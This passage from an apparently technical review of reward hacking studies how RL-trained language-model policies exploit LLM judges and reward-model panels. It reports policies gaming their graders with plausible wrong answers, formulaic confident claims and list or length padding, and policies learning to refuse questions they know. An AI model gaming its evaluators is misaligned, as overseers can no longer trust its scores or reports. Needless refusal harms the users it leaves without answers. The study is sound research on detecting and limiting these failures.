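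No combination raised average accuracy on the new problems by more than 4 points, about the size of the sampling error, at any stage. But the judges accepted a growing share of the answers in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded this. The table shows the results for the 0.5B policy after 150 steps.

| Judge | Discrimination before training | Correct answers | Answers accepted | Rejection ability lost |
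|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 33% → 30% | 60% → 88% | 67% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 33% → 21% | 59% → 94% | 85% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 33% → 11% | 60% → 91% | 83% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% | 98% |

Discrimination is the chance that the judge gives a random correct solution a higher score than a random wrong one. The last column compares how often the judge rejected wrong answers before training and near the end. The Qwen 7B judge, for example, rejected 84% of wrong answers at first and 53% later, a relative drop of 37%.

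More discriminating judges lost less of this ability (rank correlation −0.69 across all 12 combinations, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each family, the larger judge also lost less. But size predicted the loss poorly across families, since the three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters lost 37%, 67% and 85%. Even the best judge in the table accepted 58% of the answers when only 33% were correct.

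To check whether the policies could have improved, Wang repeated the training with the true answer as the reward. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judges were why it had made no progress before. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which could be chance, so perhaps no reward would have improved it in such a short run. But its accuracy didn't fall by more than a point, whereas most of the judges made it much worse.

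The share of correct answers during training was misleading. With the Qwen 3B judge, it rose from 24% to 39% for the smaller policy because the policy's random samples were converging on its most probable answer. The accuracy of that answer hardly changed. The same happened when the reward was based on the true answer. A developer should therefore test a policy on new problems, using its most probable answer to each.

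The 0.5B policy fooled the Qwen 3B judge 3.5 times sooner than the 1.5B policy fooled the Qwen 7B judge, even though the gap in ability between judge and policy was larger in the first pair. This is evidence against the view of some researchers that hacking depends mainly on this gap, since a larger gap should then delay it. However, with only 12 combinations, Wang couldn't fully separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's own quality. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and the two solved problems about equally well, so the results give little evidence about judges that are weaker than the models they grade.

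The wrong answers that judges accepted usually looked ordinary. In a sample of 220, the first mistake was most often a wrong plan (127 answers) or an arithmetic slip (54). The accepted answers were generally no longer than the wrong answers that judges rejected, so a filter for long or strange text would miss most of them.

Wang also showed some of these answers to the Llama 3B judge, which had played no part in those runs. Answers that had fooled the Qwen 1.5B judge hardly fooled the Llama judge. Answers that had fooled the larger Qwen judges fooled it more often, reducing its ability to reject wrong answers by 7% to 36%. The higher figures may be slightly too high, because some answers counted as wrong were correct. Still, policies trained against better judges may exploit mistakes that more judges share.

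### Predicting which flaw comes first

Wang's policies produced plausible wrong answers from the beginning, so training could reinforce them right away. Judges also accept some worthless answers that a policy rarely writes. GRPO can reinforce these only if the policy happens to produce one and the judge rewards it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, proposed a way to predict which of these flaws a policy will exploit first. They calculate a pattern's exposure, which is the number of rewarded answers with that pattern to expect in each training step:

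exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the pattern × share of those that the judge wrongly accepts.

Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per step. If 1.5% of the answers have pattern X and the judge accepts X 60% of the time, the exposure of X is 256 × 0.015 × 0.60 = 2.3. If only 0.5% have pattern Y but the judge accepts Y 90% of the time, the exposure of Y is 256 × 0.005 × 0.90 = 1.2. The judge is more vulnerable to Y, but the policy should exploit X first because X earns twice as many rewards per step.

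Lyu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and seven judges. Unlike Wang's judges, these could see the correct answer and only had to decide whether the policy's answer matched it. The team studied 14 kinds of answer that contained no real mathematics. The policy wrote only 19 of these in 174,760 answers, so the team added them to the examples used to fine-tune the policy before GRPO. Each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the team rotated these rates so that a kind's frequency didn't depend on how often the judges accepted it. They recorded every exposure before GRPO began.

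The policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In each of those 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern was the one the judge accepted most often in only 6 of the runs, and the one the policy produced most often in only 2. The policy did not exploit any pattern with an exposure below 1.92 in the main runs.

In six more runs, the team added only two patterns, together making up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. In one run, which was close to the worked example, one pattern appeared in 2.1% of answers. The judge accepted it 61% of the time, and its exposure was 3.3. The other pattern appeared in 0.6% of answers, with a 90% acceptance rate and an exposure of 1.4. The policy began exploiting the more common pattern at step 60. In all six runs, exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first.

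The exposure also gives a rough estimate of when exploitation begins. In the main runs, it began after about 280 steps divided by the exposure, or around step 120 for an exposure of 2.3. It began somewhat sooner when there were only two patterns.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether the policy would exploit it. Training one judge specifically to check mathematics raised its accuracy from 93.3% to 97.9%, but the trained judge accepted one worthless pattern 63% of the time, compared with 13% for the original model. On hard problems, the policy exploited the trained judge in all three runs and the original in one of three. Wang's finding that more discriminating judges lose less is compatible with this, because the hacked answers in Wang's runs resembled the ordinary wrong answers used to measure discrimination.

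All the exploitation took place on hard problems, which the policy could rarely solve. In a GRPO group of eight where the judge accepts a share q of the answers, each accepted answer has an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q)).

If the judge accepts only one of the eight answers, that answer's advantage is about 2.5. If it accepts six, each accepted answer's advantage is only about 0.5. A worthless answer that the judge accepts on a hard problem is often the only success in its group, so it changes the policy much more than one accepted on an easy problem. Many developers prefer to train on hard problems because the policy learns little from easy ones, but this also makes hacking more likely unless the judge is robust.

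Exposure doesn't predict what happens after the first exploit. At first, the judge accepts about a fifth of the answers to hard problems, so any pattern with a higher acceptance rate tends to gain. Once one pattern fills most of each group, another can gain only if the judge accepts it even more often. In four of the six runs with two patterns, the pattern with the higher acceptance rate lost at first. In three of those four, it had replaced the original winner by step 300. A serious flaw can therefore matter later even if its exposure is low at the start.

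Fixing one flaw delayed exploitation only briefly. The team repeated four runs with a rule that automatically rejected one pattern. In two of these runs, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first, and the policy began exploiting a different one only 10 or 20 steps later than in the original run. Exposure correctly predicted the first pattern in three of the four runs.

Exposure has a smaller advantage in predicting which patterns a policy will exploit at all. It ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the judge's acceptance rate alone. Lyu and colleagues deliberately made frequency and acceptance vary independently. Outside that setup, if policies tend to produce the patterns that judges accept, the acceptance rate alone might predict exploitation almost as well.

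The audit is still worth doing because it needs little data. Measuring acceptance rates took 471 problems, and measuring frequencies took 4,000 sampled answers, about 5% of the answers in one training run. A developer with a panel would use the acceptance rate of the panel's combined verdict. Recent judges still need checking. Qwen3.6-35B accepted one of the 14 worthless patterns on 84.7% of problems, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted none of them on more than 1.5%.

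### Larger policies and flaws that nobody planted

Wang and Lyu and colleagues used policies with at most 1.5 billion parameters, far smaller than the models that leading developers train. There is some evidence that larger policies behave similarly. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma policy on its own judgments of its solutions to school math problems. In three of five runs, the pass rate rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, while the share of correct solutions stayed near 24%. In the other two runs, the pass rate fell slightly.

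A Qwen judge that wasn't used in training also accepted more wrong solutions in two of the successful hacks. Its acceptance rate rose from 35% to 62% in one and 64% in the other. Gemma and Qwen are different model families, so a judge from a second family isn't always enough to stop an exploit. The hacking disappeared when the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's solution and then compared the answers. This judge accepted only about 0.5% of wrong solutions, but the policy didn't become noticeably more accurate.

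*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters also exploited the model that graded them. These tests still cover a narrow range of sizes. A more capable policy might solve more problems correctly and have less to gain from hacking, or it might find exploits that a smaller one can't.

Another limitation is that Lyu and colleagues planted the flaws by adding worthless answers to the fine-tuning data. When they added none, the policy exploited nothing in 300 steps. Their experiment tests which flaw comes first when a policy already produces several, but doesn't show how a policy discovers one by itself. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a similar limitation because it builds known biases into the judge.

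Policies sometimes find flaws that nobody planted in the judge. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes an agent that learned to fill its output with increasingly complex text until the judge wrongly accepted it. The developers added a general check on style, which stopped this exploit and prevented further hacking in their follow-up experiments.

The Llama policy's refusal strategy also arose without being planted, and was harder to fix. It took at least 700 steps to raise the score, while Lyu and colleagues stopped training at 300 steps and Wang at 150 to 250. A short trial run could therefore miss such an exploit, and so could an audit that checks the starting policy's answers for known patterns. A developer can repeat the audit on later versions of the policy and read a sample of the highest-scoring answers each time, especially after a sudden rise in the score.

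## Which errors averaging over judges removes and which it leaves

If a policy can exploit one judge, an obvious defense is to average the scores of several judges. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) worked out how much this helps a developer who keeps the best of K answers.

### Shared and peculiar errors

For a given prompt, Afrin and Shihab write judge j's score for answer a as

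score = q(a) + b_j + e_j(a).

Here q(a) is the answer's true quality. The offset b_j is the same for every answer to the prompt, for example when a judge scores all poetry generously. The error e_j(a) depends on the answer and averages to zero over the answers the policy might write.

The offset does no harm in best-of-K selection or GRPO, which only compare answers to the same prompt. The error is what a policy can exploit, and it has two parts:

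e_j(a) = c(a) + u_j(a).

The shared error c(a) is the same for every judge. If all the judges give an extra point for markdown, that point is part of c(a). The peculiar error u_j(a) is specific to judge j, which may, for example, have misread a date. In the simplest version of the theory, the shared and peculiar errors are independent of each other, and the peculiar errors of different judges are also independent.

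Averaging J judges leaves c as it was, because the mean of J copies of c is c. The peculiar errors partly cancel, and the variance of their mean is Var(u)/J. The variances of independent parts add up, so

variance of the panel's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

Suppose each judge's error has a variance of 1 and any two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.4. Then Var(c) is 0.4 and Var(u) is 0.6. The average of four judges has an error variance of 0.4 + 0.6/4 = 0.55, and the average of a hundred has 0.406. Adding more judges can't bring it below 0.4. This is the Kish formula in another form, and 1/0.55 is the 1.82 effective judges it gives for the panel of four.

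A correlation of 0.4 between judges' errors is realistic. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found 0.39 on one dataset, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found 0.56 among judges from the GPT, Claude and Grok families. Those figures are for right-or-wrong verdicts, and errors in scores may behave differently. In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), language models' errors in estimating quantities had correlations of 0.70 to 0.95.

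### What disagreement measures

A natural way to look for unreliable scores is to check where the judges disagree. Let disagreement be the average squared distance between the judges' scores and the panel's mean. If the judges have the same offset, its expected value is

(J − 1)/J × Var(u).

An error that all the judges share shifts every score and the mean by the same amount, so it doesn't change how much the judges disagree. Disagreement therefore measures only the part of the error that averaging reduces.

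Correlated errors can make a bad panel look good because they reduce the disagreement between its judges. Suppose two panels each have four judges, and each judge's error has a variance of 1. In the first panel the errors are independent, so the expected disagreement is 0.75 and the panel's error variance is 0.25. In the second, the errors have a correlation of 0.9, so the expected disagreement is only a tenth as large, at 0.075, but the error variance is nearly four times as large, at 0.925.

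Judges can also disagree because one scores every response to a prompt higher than another does by a constant amount. This difference doesn't change which response is selected, and a developer can remove it by subtracting each judge's average score for the prompt from that judge's scores before measuring disagreement.

Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, measured shared errors on a different kind of panel. Six language models answered 60 survey questions as if they were people from 12 countries, and Zerhoudi compared their answers with real survey results. The models shared 58% of their error variance. About two thirds of this shared variance was the same in every country, so it cancelled in comparisons between countries, much as an offset common to all answers to one prompt cancels when those answers are compared.

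Disagreement was a better warning sign for estimates of the difference between two countries, where part of the shared error cancelled. For these estimates, a bad one had more disagreement than a good one 87% of the time, compared with 71% for estimates about a single country. Zerhoudi then used human responses from seven countries to estimate the constant part of the shared error on each question, and subtracted it from the estimates for the other five countries. This reduced the average error from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points but did not change the disagreement.

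Disagreement between judges might still help in choosing which prompts to train on. In a small pilot, Afrin and Shihab trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy either on the prompts where the judges disagreed most or on the same number of random prompts. A held-out judge scored the policy trained on disputed prompts slightly higher in all three runs, by 0.023 points on average. But the 95% interval, from −0.023 to 0.069, includes zero, so the pilot doesn't establish a benefit.

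### Why the panel's scores can't reveal a shared error

Suppose a panel's mean scores are 8 for answer A and 6 for answer B. There are at least two explanations:

| Explanation | True quality of A and B | Shared error on A and B | Mean scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 8 and 6 | 0 and 0 | 8 and 6 |
| A only looks better | 7 and 7 | +1 and −1 | 8 and 6 |

Even each judge's separate scores can be the same whether an answer is better or all the judges share an error in its favor. Afrin and Shihab prove that adding any amount to an answer's quality and subtracting it from every judge's error on that answer leaves all the scores unchanged. The disagreement between judges, and anything else calculated from the scores, is therefore unchanged too. More judges or more prompts don't help, because the same two explanations fit the new scores as well.

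A developer needs either an anchor or an assumption to decide which shared factor is quality. CARE usually assumes that quality is the strongest shared factor. Zhao and colleagues also suggest assuming that quality is the factor that affects all the judges about equally, but a preference for markdown could fit that description too.

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove a similar limit for votes between pairs of answers. If annotators may be biased toward some feature, their votes show how much more biased one annotator is than another, but not how biased they all are. The votes would look the same whether all the annotators shared a bias toward the feature or the feature really made answers better.

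They also showed how a shared bias affects training. They had 60 simulated annotators, with different degrees of bias toward women's names, vote on answers signed with a first name. They then trained a small Qwen policy on the votes with direct preference optimization (DPO), which, like SimPO, needs no separate reward model. The policy's probability of signing with a woman's name rose from 50% to 96%. The policy couldn't learn how individual annotators' biases differed from the average, because it had no information about who cast each vote.

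Adding a bias term to the training loss held the figure to about 55%. But Ferrara and colleagues had to specify the feature in advance and treat the original 50% as the right rate, because they couldn't determine either from the votes.

### How far selection overstates quality

How much best-of-K selection overstates quality depends on v, which measures the spread of the panel's errors. If the errors are normally distributed, v is their variance. Otherwise, v has to be large enough that the errors are sub-Gaussian, which roughly means that extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v.

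Afrin and Shihab prove that, apart from any offset, the winner's score exceeds its true quality on average by at most

√(2v log K),

where log is the natural logarithm. The winner's error can't exceed the largest error among the K answers, so it is enough to limit the largest. For any positive number t, the exponential of t times the largest error is at most the sum of the exponentials for all K answers. Each of those averages at most exp(t²v/2). The largest error therefore averages at most (log K)/t + tv/2, which is smallest when t is √(2 log K / v). Substituting that value gives the bound.

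The table shows this calculation for K = 16, with an error variance of 1 for each judge. The last column gives the actual average overstatement if the errors are independent of true quality, both are normally distributed, and true quality has a variance of 1.

| Panel | v | Bound | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1.00 | 2.35 | 1.25 |
| Four judges, correlation 0.4 | 0.55 | 1.75 | 0.78 |
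| Unlimited judges, correlation 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.49 | 0.60 |
| Four independent judges | 0.25 | 1.18 | 0.39 |

Going from one judge to four correlated judges lowers the bound by about a quarter. Adding more judges, however many, lowers it by at most another 15%, which is still higher than the bound for four independent judges. A developer with four judges would therefore gain more from replacing some of them with less correlated judges of similar accuracy than from adding more of the same kind.

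A bigger search gradually cancels the benefit of the panel. The bound reaches the single judge's 2.35 when K is about 155 with four correlated judges, and when K is 1,024 with an unlimited number of them.

The average quality lost by not picking the best answer in the pool is at most twice the bound, or 3.49 for the four correlated judges. In simulations of 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and K, with normal errors, Afrin and Shihab found that the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound, and the average loss never exceeded 12% of its bound. The bounds are therefore more useful for comparing panels than for predicting how large the overstatement or loss will be.

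### What the assumptions exclude

A developer can't always use the measured error variance as v. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that earns 8 undeserved points from every judge, and the judges make no other mistakes. The error variance is then 0.064, and using it as v would give an upper limit of 0.94 points on the average overstatement of the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers. But 63% of sets of 1,000 answers contain the trick at least once, so if the answers are otherwise about equally good, the actual average overstatement is about 5 points.

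*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that selecting for ever higher scores keeps raising quality if errors are independent of quality, large errors are rare enough, and quality has no upper limit. If large errors are too common, scores can keep rising without quality improving, even with a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) proves that correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose three judges each err on 20 of 100 items, and any two of them err together on 10, which gives a correlation of 0.375. If all three err together on the same 10 items, the majority is wrong on 10 items. If each pair errs together on a different 10 items, the judges never all fail at once, but the majority is wrong on 30.

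Most importantly, the bound does not cover a policy that changes during training. It assumes that the K answers come from a distribution for which the formula's v is correct, and reinforcement learning changes that distribution. In the earlier example, training could make a trick found in one answer in 1,000 appear in nearly every answer. The overstatement would then approach 8 points even with K = 1.

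The error would also become harder to notice. Once every answer contains the trick, the judges overrate them all by the same 8 points, which become part of the offset. A developer who measured the error variance on the new answers would find it close to zero.

Afrin and Shihab extend the bound to searches in which each new answer can depend on earlier scores. The extension assumes that the next error averages zero and has the same limit on its spread, whatever has happened so far. A policy trained toward the judges' mistakes can break this assumption, and they state that their result doesn't cover policies and judges that change together. For GRPO, the formula can describe one group of answers from the current policy if v is estimated on that policy's answers, but it can't describe a whole training run.

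The theory also needs scores on a common scale, so that a point from one judge means the same as a point from another. Rankings such as those from J1 to J4 have no such scale. The limit on detecting shared errors still applies to rankings, since all four judges could put the same pair in the wrong order.

### Why one noisy anchor isn't enough

A developer can estimate the panel's error by subtracting an anchor's score from the panel's mean. But the anchor's score also has error, so the difference is the panel's error minus the anchor's. If those errors are independent, their variances add. A panel with an error variance of 0.55, measured against an anchor with an error variance of 0.5, appears to have an error variance of 1.05. The extra 0.5 looks like error the judges share, because the anchor's error changes every judge's measured error by the same amount.

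Using two anchors solves this if their errors are independent of each other and of the panel's. The difference between the panel and one anchor then has only the panel's error in common with the difference between the panel and the other anchor. So

covariance of (panel − anchor 1) and (panel − anchor 2) = variance of the panel's error.

To keep offsets out of the estimate, Afrin and Shihab use two answers to each prompt. They calculate how much each difference changes from one answer to the other, multiply the two changes, and halve the average product.

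A simulation with a true variance of 0.625 tested the covariance formula. As the variance of the anchors' noise rose, the estimate from one anchor also rose, while the estimate from two anchors stayed almost the same.

| Variance of each anchor's noise | Estimate from one anchor | Estimate from two anchors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.621 | 0.621 |
| 0.25 | 0.871 | 0.622 |
| 0.50 | 1.121 | 0.623 |
| 1.00 | 1.626 | 0.623 |

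The simulated anchors were independent by design, but real ones may not be. If both anchors shared half of the judges' common error, the estimate for the panel of four would fall from 0.55 to 0.25, the figure for four independent judges. Afrin and Shihab recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a held-out judge, rather than two similar language models.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, simulated a developer using one trusted anchor to check a second anchor, whose errors had a correlation of 0.5 with the judges' shared error. The estimate of that correlation was right when the trusted anchor was clean. When the trusted anchor's own correlation with the shared error was 0.6, the estimate was zero, so the second anchor looked clean too.

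Sunkavalli's method estimates how far each anchor shares the judges' errors, using at least two judges and two anchors. It assumes that all the judges respond equally strongly to quality and to a single shared error. A preliminary test rejected this assumption for both real panels Sunkavalli tried, one of three people rating stories and one of six LLM judges from different providers. When applied to the LLM judges anyway, the method gave a correlation of 0.89 for an anchor constructed to share none of their errors. The method is also unsafe for judges that share a prompt template, as those on many panels do.

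### Tests with real reward models

Afrin and Shihab tested best-of-32 selection with five reward models (three DeBERTa, one Gemma and one Mistral). Two small models wrote answers to 200 test prompts, and a Llama reward model from outside the panel was used as a proxy for true quality. The table compares one DeBERTa judge with a panel of four, using standardized scores.

| Model that wrote the answers | Overstatement, one judge | Overstatement, four judges | Quality lost, one judge | Quality lost, four judges |
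|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 1.19 | 0.80 | 1.80 | 1.62 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.27 | 0.69 | 1.72 | 1.45 |

The panel cut overstatement by 33% to 46% but the loss in quality by only 10% to 16%. Its four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. That figure may be too low, because noise in the single Llama anchor would make the judges look more correlated than they are. The comparison also mixes the effects of adding judges and changing which models judge.

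A further test avoided both problems. Afrin and Shihab tried all 31 possible panels of the five models on the same solutions to school mathematics problems, and used the answer key to measure quality. The five-judge panel picked a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Its scores also overstated quality by 0.107 less on the test's score scale (0.080 to 0.139).

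They then compared ways of combining the five judges on 120 test problems, 44 of which had at least one correct solution among the 32 candidates. Plain averaging picked a correct solution for 12 problems, CARE for 11, and the best single judge for 9. Taking the lowest score, penalizing disagreement, and choosing weights to minimize the error variance each picked a correct solution for 13. None of these differences from plain averaging was statistically reliable. Only 3% of SmolLM2's attempts were correct, so the test gives little evidence about how well these methods choose between several good answers.

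Anchors were the weakest part of the real-model tests. Afrin and Shihab compared two anchors, which were held-out reward models from the Llama and Mistral families. The two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the estimated loss in quality was 4.0 with one anchor and 7.3 with the other. Developers depend most on such anchors for open-ended tasks, because these usually have no answer key.

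Afrin and Shihab also tried to use the two-anchor estimate to calculate a bound that would hold with high probability, by adding a margin for sampling error to the estimated variance. On the mathematics problems, they used the answer key as one anchor and the Llama reward model as the other, with 80 pairs of solutions. The median estimated variance was 0.017, but the margin was 0.61. In all 855 cases, the bound was no tighter than the limits of the score scale. Shrinking the margin to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs, and a developer with that many trusted labels could train on them directly.

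## Whether a panel prevents reward hacking in practice

Afrin and Shihab's bound doesn't cover a policy that changes as it trains, so only experiments can show how well a panel prevents reward hacking. The earliest experiments used ensembles (groups of reward models trained on the same labels) rather than panels of LLM judges.

### Ensembles of reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the gold-model experiments of Gao and colleagues with five small reward models in place of one. They compared three ways of combining the five scores:

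- the mean
- the lowest score, or worst case
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, which penalizes uncertainty.

Suppose four models score an answer at 5 and the fifth scores it at 9. The mean is 5.8, the lowest score is 5, and the penalized score with λ at 0.5 is 4.5. An answer that all five models score at 5.5 would rank below this one by the mean, but above it by the lowest score or the penalized score.

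In best-of-K selection with K up to 12,500, all three rules raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average for single reward models. When Coste and colleagues deliberately mislabeled a quarter of the training pairs, the gain reached about 75%, and only the mean still led to hacking. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced hacking but didn't prevent it by themselves. Adding a small KL penalty prevented it without noticeably lowering quality. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered quality considerably.

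The five models shared a base model and training labels and differed only in their random seeds. An ensemble like this can cancel errors that vary from one training run to the next, which probably explains why it helped most when the labels were noisy.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether more varied models would do better. The researchers pretrained five language models from scratch and turned each into five reward models, so that they could compare ensembles with members from different pretraining runs to ensembles with members from the same run. The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary answers, but two models from different pretraining runs ranked different answers first among 16 candidates more than half the time.

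On summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-K selection with a single reward model beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time. An ensemble with shared pretraining won 87.3% of the time, and one with separate pretraining won 90%. Averaging the ensemble's scores worked about as well as any other rule for combining them, and taking the lowest score did worse overall. The advantage of cautious rules in the earlier study therefore didn't fully carry over to human labels.

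Using the lowest score also requires the models to score on a common scale, which training on pairs doesn't ensure. Otherwise, the lowest score may come from whichever model tends to give lower scores. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore trained their models to keep the average score for each pair close to zero.

Some forms of hacking survived even in the most varied ensembles, because all five members rewarded them:

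- Policies trained to be helpful wrote about half their answers as lists, compared with 8% of the answers in the preference data.
- Policies trained to summarize wrote summaries twice as long and copied longer passages from the source.
- Policies trained to be factual wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models disagree usefully about borderline answers but can all make the same mistake on the unfamiliar answers that reinforcement learning produces.

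### Averaging four evaluators

Models from different developers have less in common than five copies of one model. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested such a panel on school mathematics with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy. An evaluator model read each solution and answered whether it was correct. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the evaluator assigned to "yes".

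At first, with the policy as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result of training on the true answers. When Rentschler and Roberts continued training for much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The solutions became formulaic, with emphatic claims that the answer was right in place of a derivation.

The next experiment averaged the log-probabilities from four evaluators: the policy itself and fixed copies of Llama 3.2, SmolLM3 and Mistral Nemo. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy had learned patterns that most of the evaluators scored highly.

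Averaging logarithms gives more weight to an objection than averaging probabilities does. If three evaluators give "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.68, but the average logarithm corresponds to a probability of only 0.29. The panel failed even though one firm objection would have greatly reduced the policy's reward. However, the panel wasn't strong, because one member was the policy itself and SmolLM3 had already been hacked when it was the only evaluator.

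A small number of correct answers helped more. Rentschler and Roberts went back to using the policy as its own evaluator, but included the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for some problems. Accuracy stayed stable when 10% of prompts included the answer, and declined only slightly when 1% did. They didn't combine this method with the panel, so the experiment doesn't show whether a panel would need fewer correct answers.

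The form of the reward may help explain why 1% was enough. Once an evaluator accepts nearly everything, its log-probabilities of "yes" are all close to 0, so the answers to a prompt barely differ in reward. On a prompt with the true answer, the evaluator can reject a wrong solution, and a "yes" probability of 0.001 gives a reward of −6.9. Rentschler and Roberts subtracted the group's mean reward but didn't divide by its spread, so the few anchored prompts could have a large effect on each update. Standard GRPO does divide by the spread, which would remove this effect, so it might need more anchored prompts.

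### Requiring three families to agree

A stricter panel rewards an answer only if every judge accepts it. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* tests this rule with judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The policy, a Qwen model, had to answer school mathematics problems without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy near 20% and left many wrong answers that the judges could be fooled into accepting.

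| Share of wrong answers accepted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| By the panel, unanimously | 41% | 73% |
| By a larger Qwen judge outside the panel | 56% | 85% |

The policy's true accuracy didn't change. When the policy trained only on its own verdicts, the larger judge's acceptance rate rose less, from 57% to 77%, although that test used more questions. Training against the panel may therefore have made wrong answers more convincing to judges outside it.

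In the runs where the policy was its own judge, the panel failed mostly because each judge became easier to fool, and only partly because the judges' errors were correlated. The three families' judges eventually accepted 91%, 57% and 92% of the policy's wrong answers. If their errors had been independent, all three would have accepted the same wrong answer 47% of the time, compared with the actual 55%. The paper also proves that no voting rule can reject wrong answers that convince every judge, as long as the rule never counts an acceptance against an answer.

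### How a strict majority removed a category

Strict judges can also cause harm by rejecting good answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied this in 814 training runs with two policies, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The policies were trained on short factual questions, which they could either answer or meet with "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and 0.5 for "I don't know". Answering therefore had a higher expected reward only if the judge had a more than 50% chance of accepting the answer.

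At their usual threshold, the judges accepted many wrong answers. Llama learned to answer almost every question and gave 18 wrong answers per 100, compared with 11 when trained on the answer key. Yue and Vance therefore raised each judge's threshold until that judge accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers.

A judge this strict has to reject many correct answers. If a share ρ of the answers is right and the judge accepts a share A of all answers, it must reject at least

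1 − A/ρ

of the right ones. About 83% of Llama's answers to one set of questions were right, so accepting 35% meant rejecting at least 58% of the right answers. The judges could still differ in which ones they rejected.

They shared uncertainty about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia and the Roman Empire. Before training, Qwen correctly named 149 of the 270 capitals in a separate test, and Llama named 187. The table shows how many of those capitals each policy refused to name after training.

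| Training reward | Qwen refuses | Llama refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 0% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Answer key with random rejections | 19% | 50% |
| OLMo-2 judge | 53% | 89% |
| Gemma-4 judge | 56% | 91% |
| Mistral Nemo judge | 64% | 94% |
| Qwen3.5 judge | 82% | 98% |
| Majority of five judges | 85% | 95% |

The random rejections made the policies abstain about as often as they did with the strict judges. Strictness alone therefore explains some of the loss, but not most of Qwen's. The policies still gave nearly all the present-day capitals they knew.

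The panel consisted of the four judges in the table and IBM's Granite 3.3, and it accepted an answer if at least three of the five did. It distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than any single judge, but its vote didn't protect the category. When one of the four judges in the table rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time, which was enough for the panel to reject it.

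The training had mainly changed when the policies gave an answer. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", policies trained on the four single judges correctly named 90% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the capitals they had refused to name.

Overall scores can hide this loss. Yue and Vance gave policies 100 points for a right answer, 50 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. Training on the strict Qwen judge raised the Qwen policy's score slightly, from 65.3 to 66.9, even though the policy now refused to name 82% of the former-state capitals it knew. The overall refusal rate also hid the loss. Across all the datasets, policies trained on strict judges refused 25.5 of every 100 questions despite knowing the answer, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with random rejections, but the strict judges had concentrated the refusals in certain kinds of question.

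As with capitals, when Llama policies trained on strict judges were given new questions about which country a place is in, they refused to answer 83% of those the untrained model had answered confidently and correctly. The figure was 42% for policies trained with random rejections and 3% for those trained with the answer key.

This differs from the hacking in the mathematics experiments, because the policy learned the judges' false rejections instead of exploiting their false acceptances. The panel graded the untrained policy's answers only once, and Yue and Vance used those verdicts throughout training. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a five-judge panel would resist new forms of reward hacking.

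### Twelve verdicts out of 750

The training set for these runs had 750 questions, of which 17 asked for the capital of a former state. Each policy answered 12 of them correctly before training. The panel rejected 11 of Qwen's correct answers and 10 of Llama's.

Yue and Vance tested whether so few verdicts could cause the refusals by copying one judge's rejections and changing only the verdicts on those 12 answers. They trained each policy twice with each version.

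| Verdicts set to "reject", out of 12 | Qwen refuses | Llama refuses |
|---|---|---|
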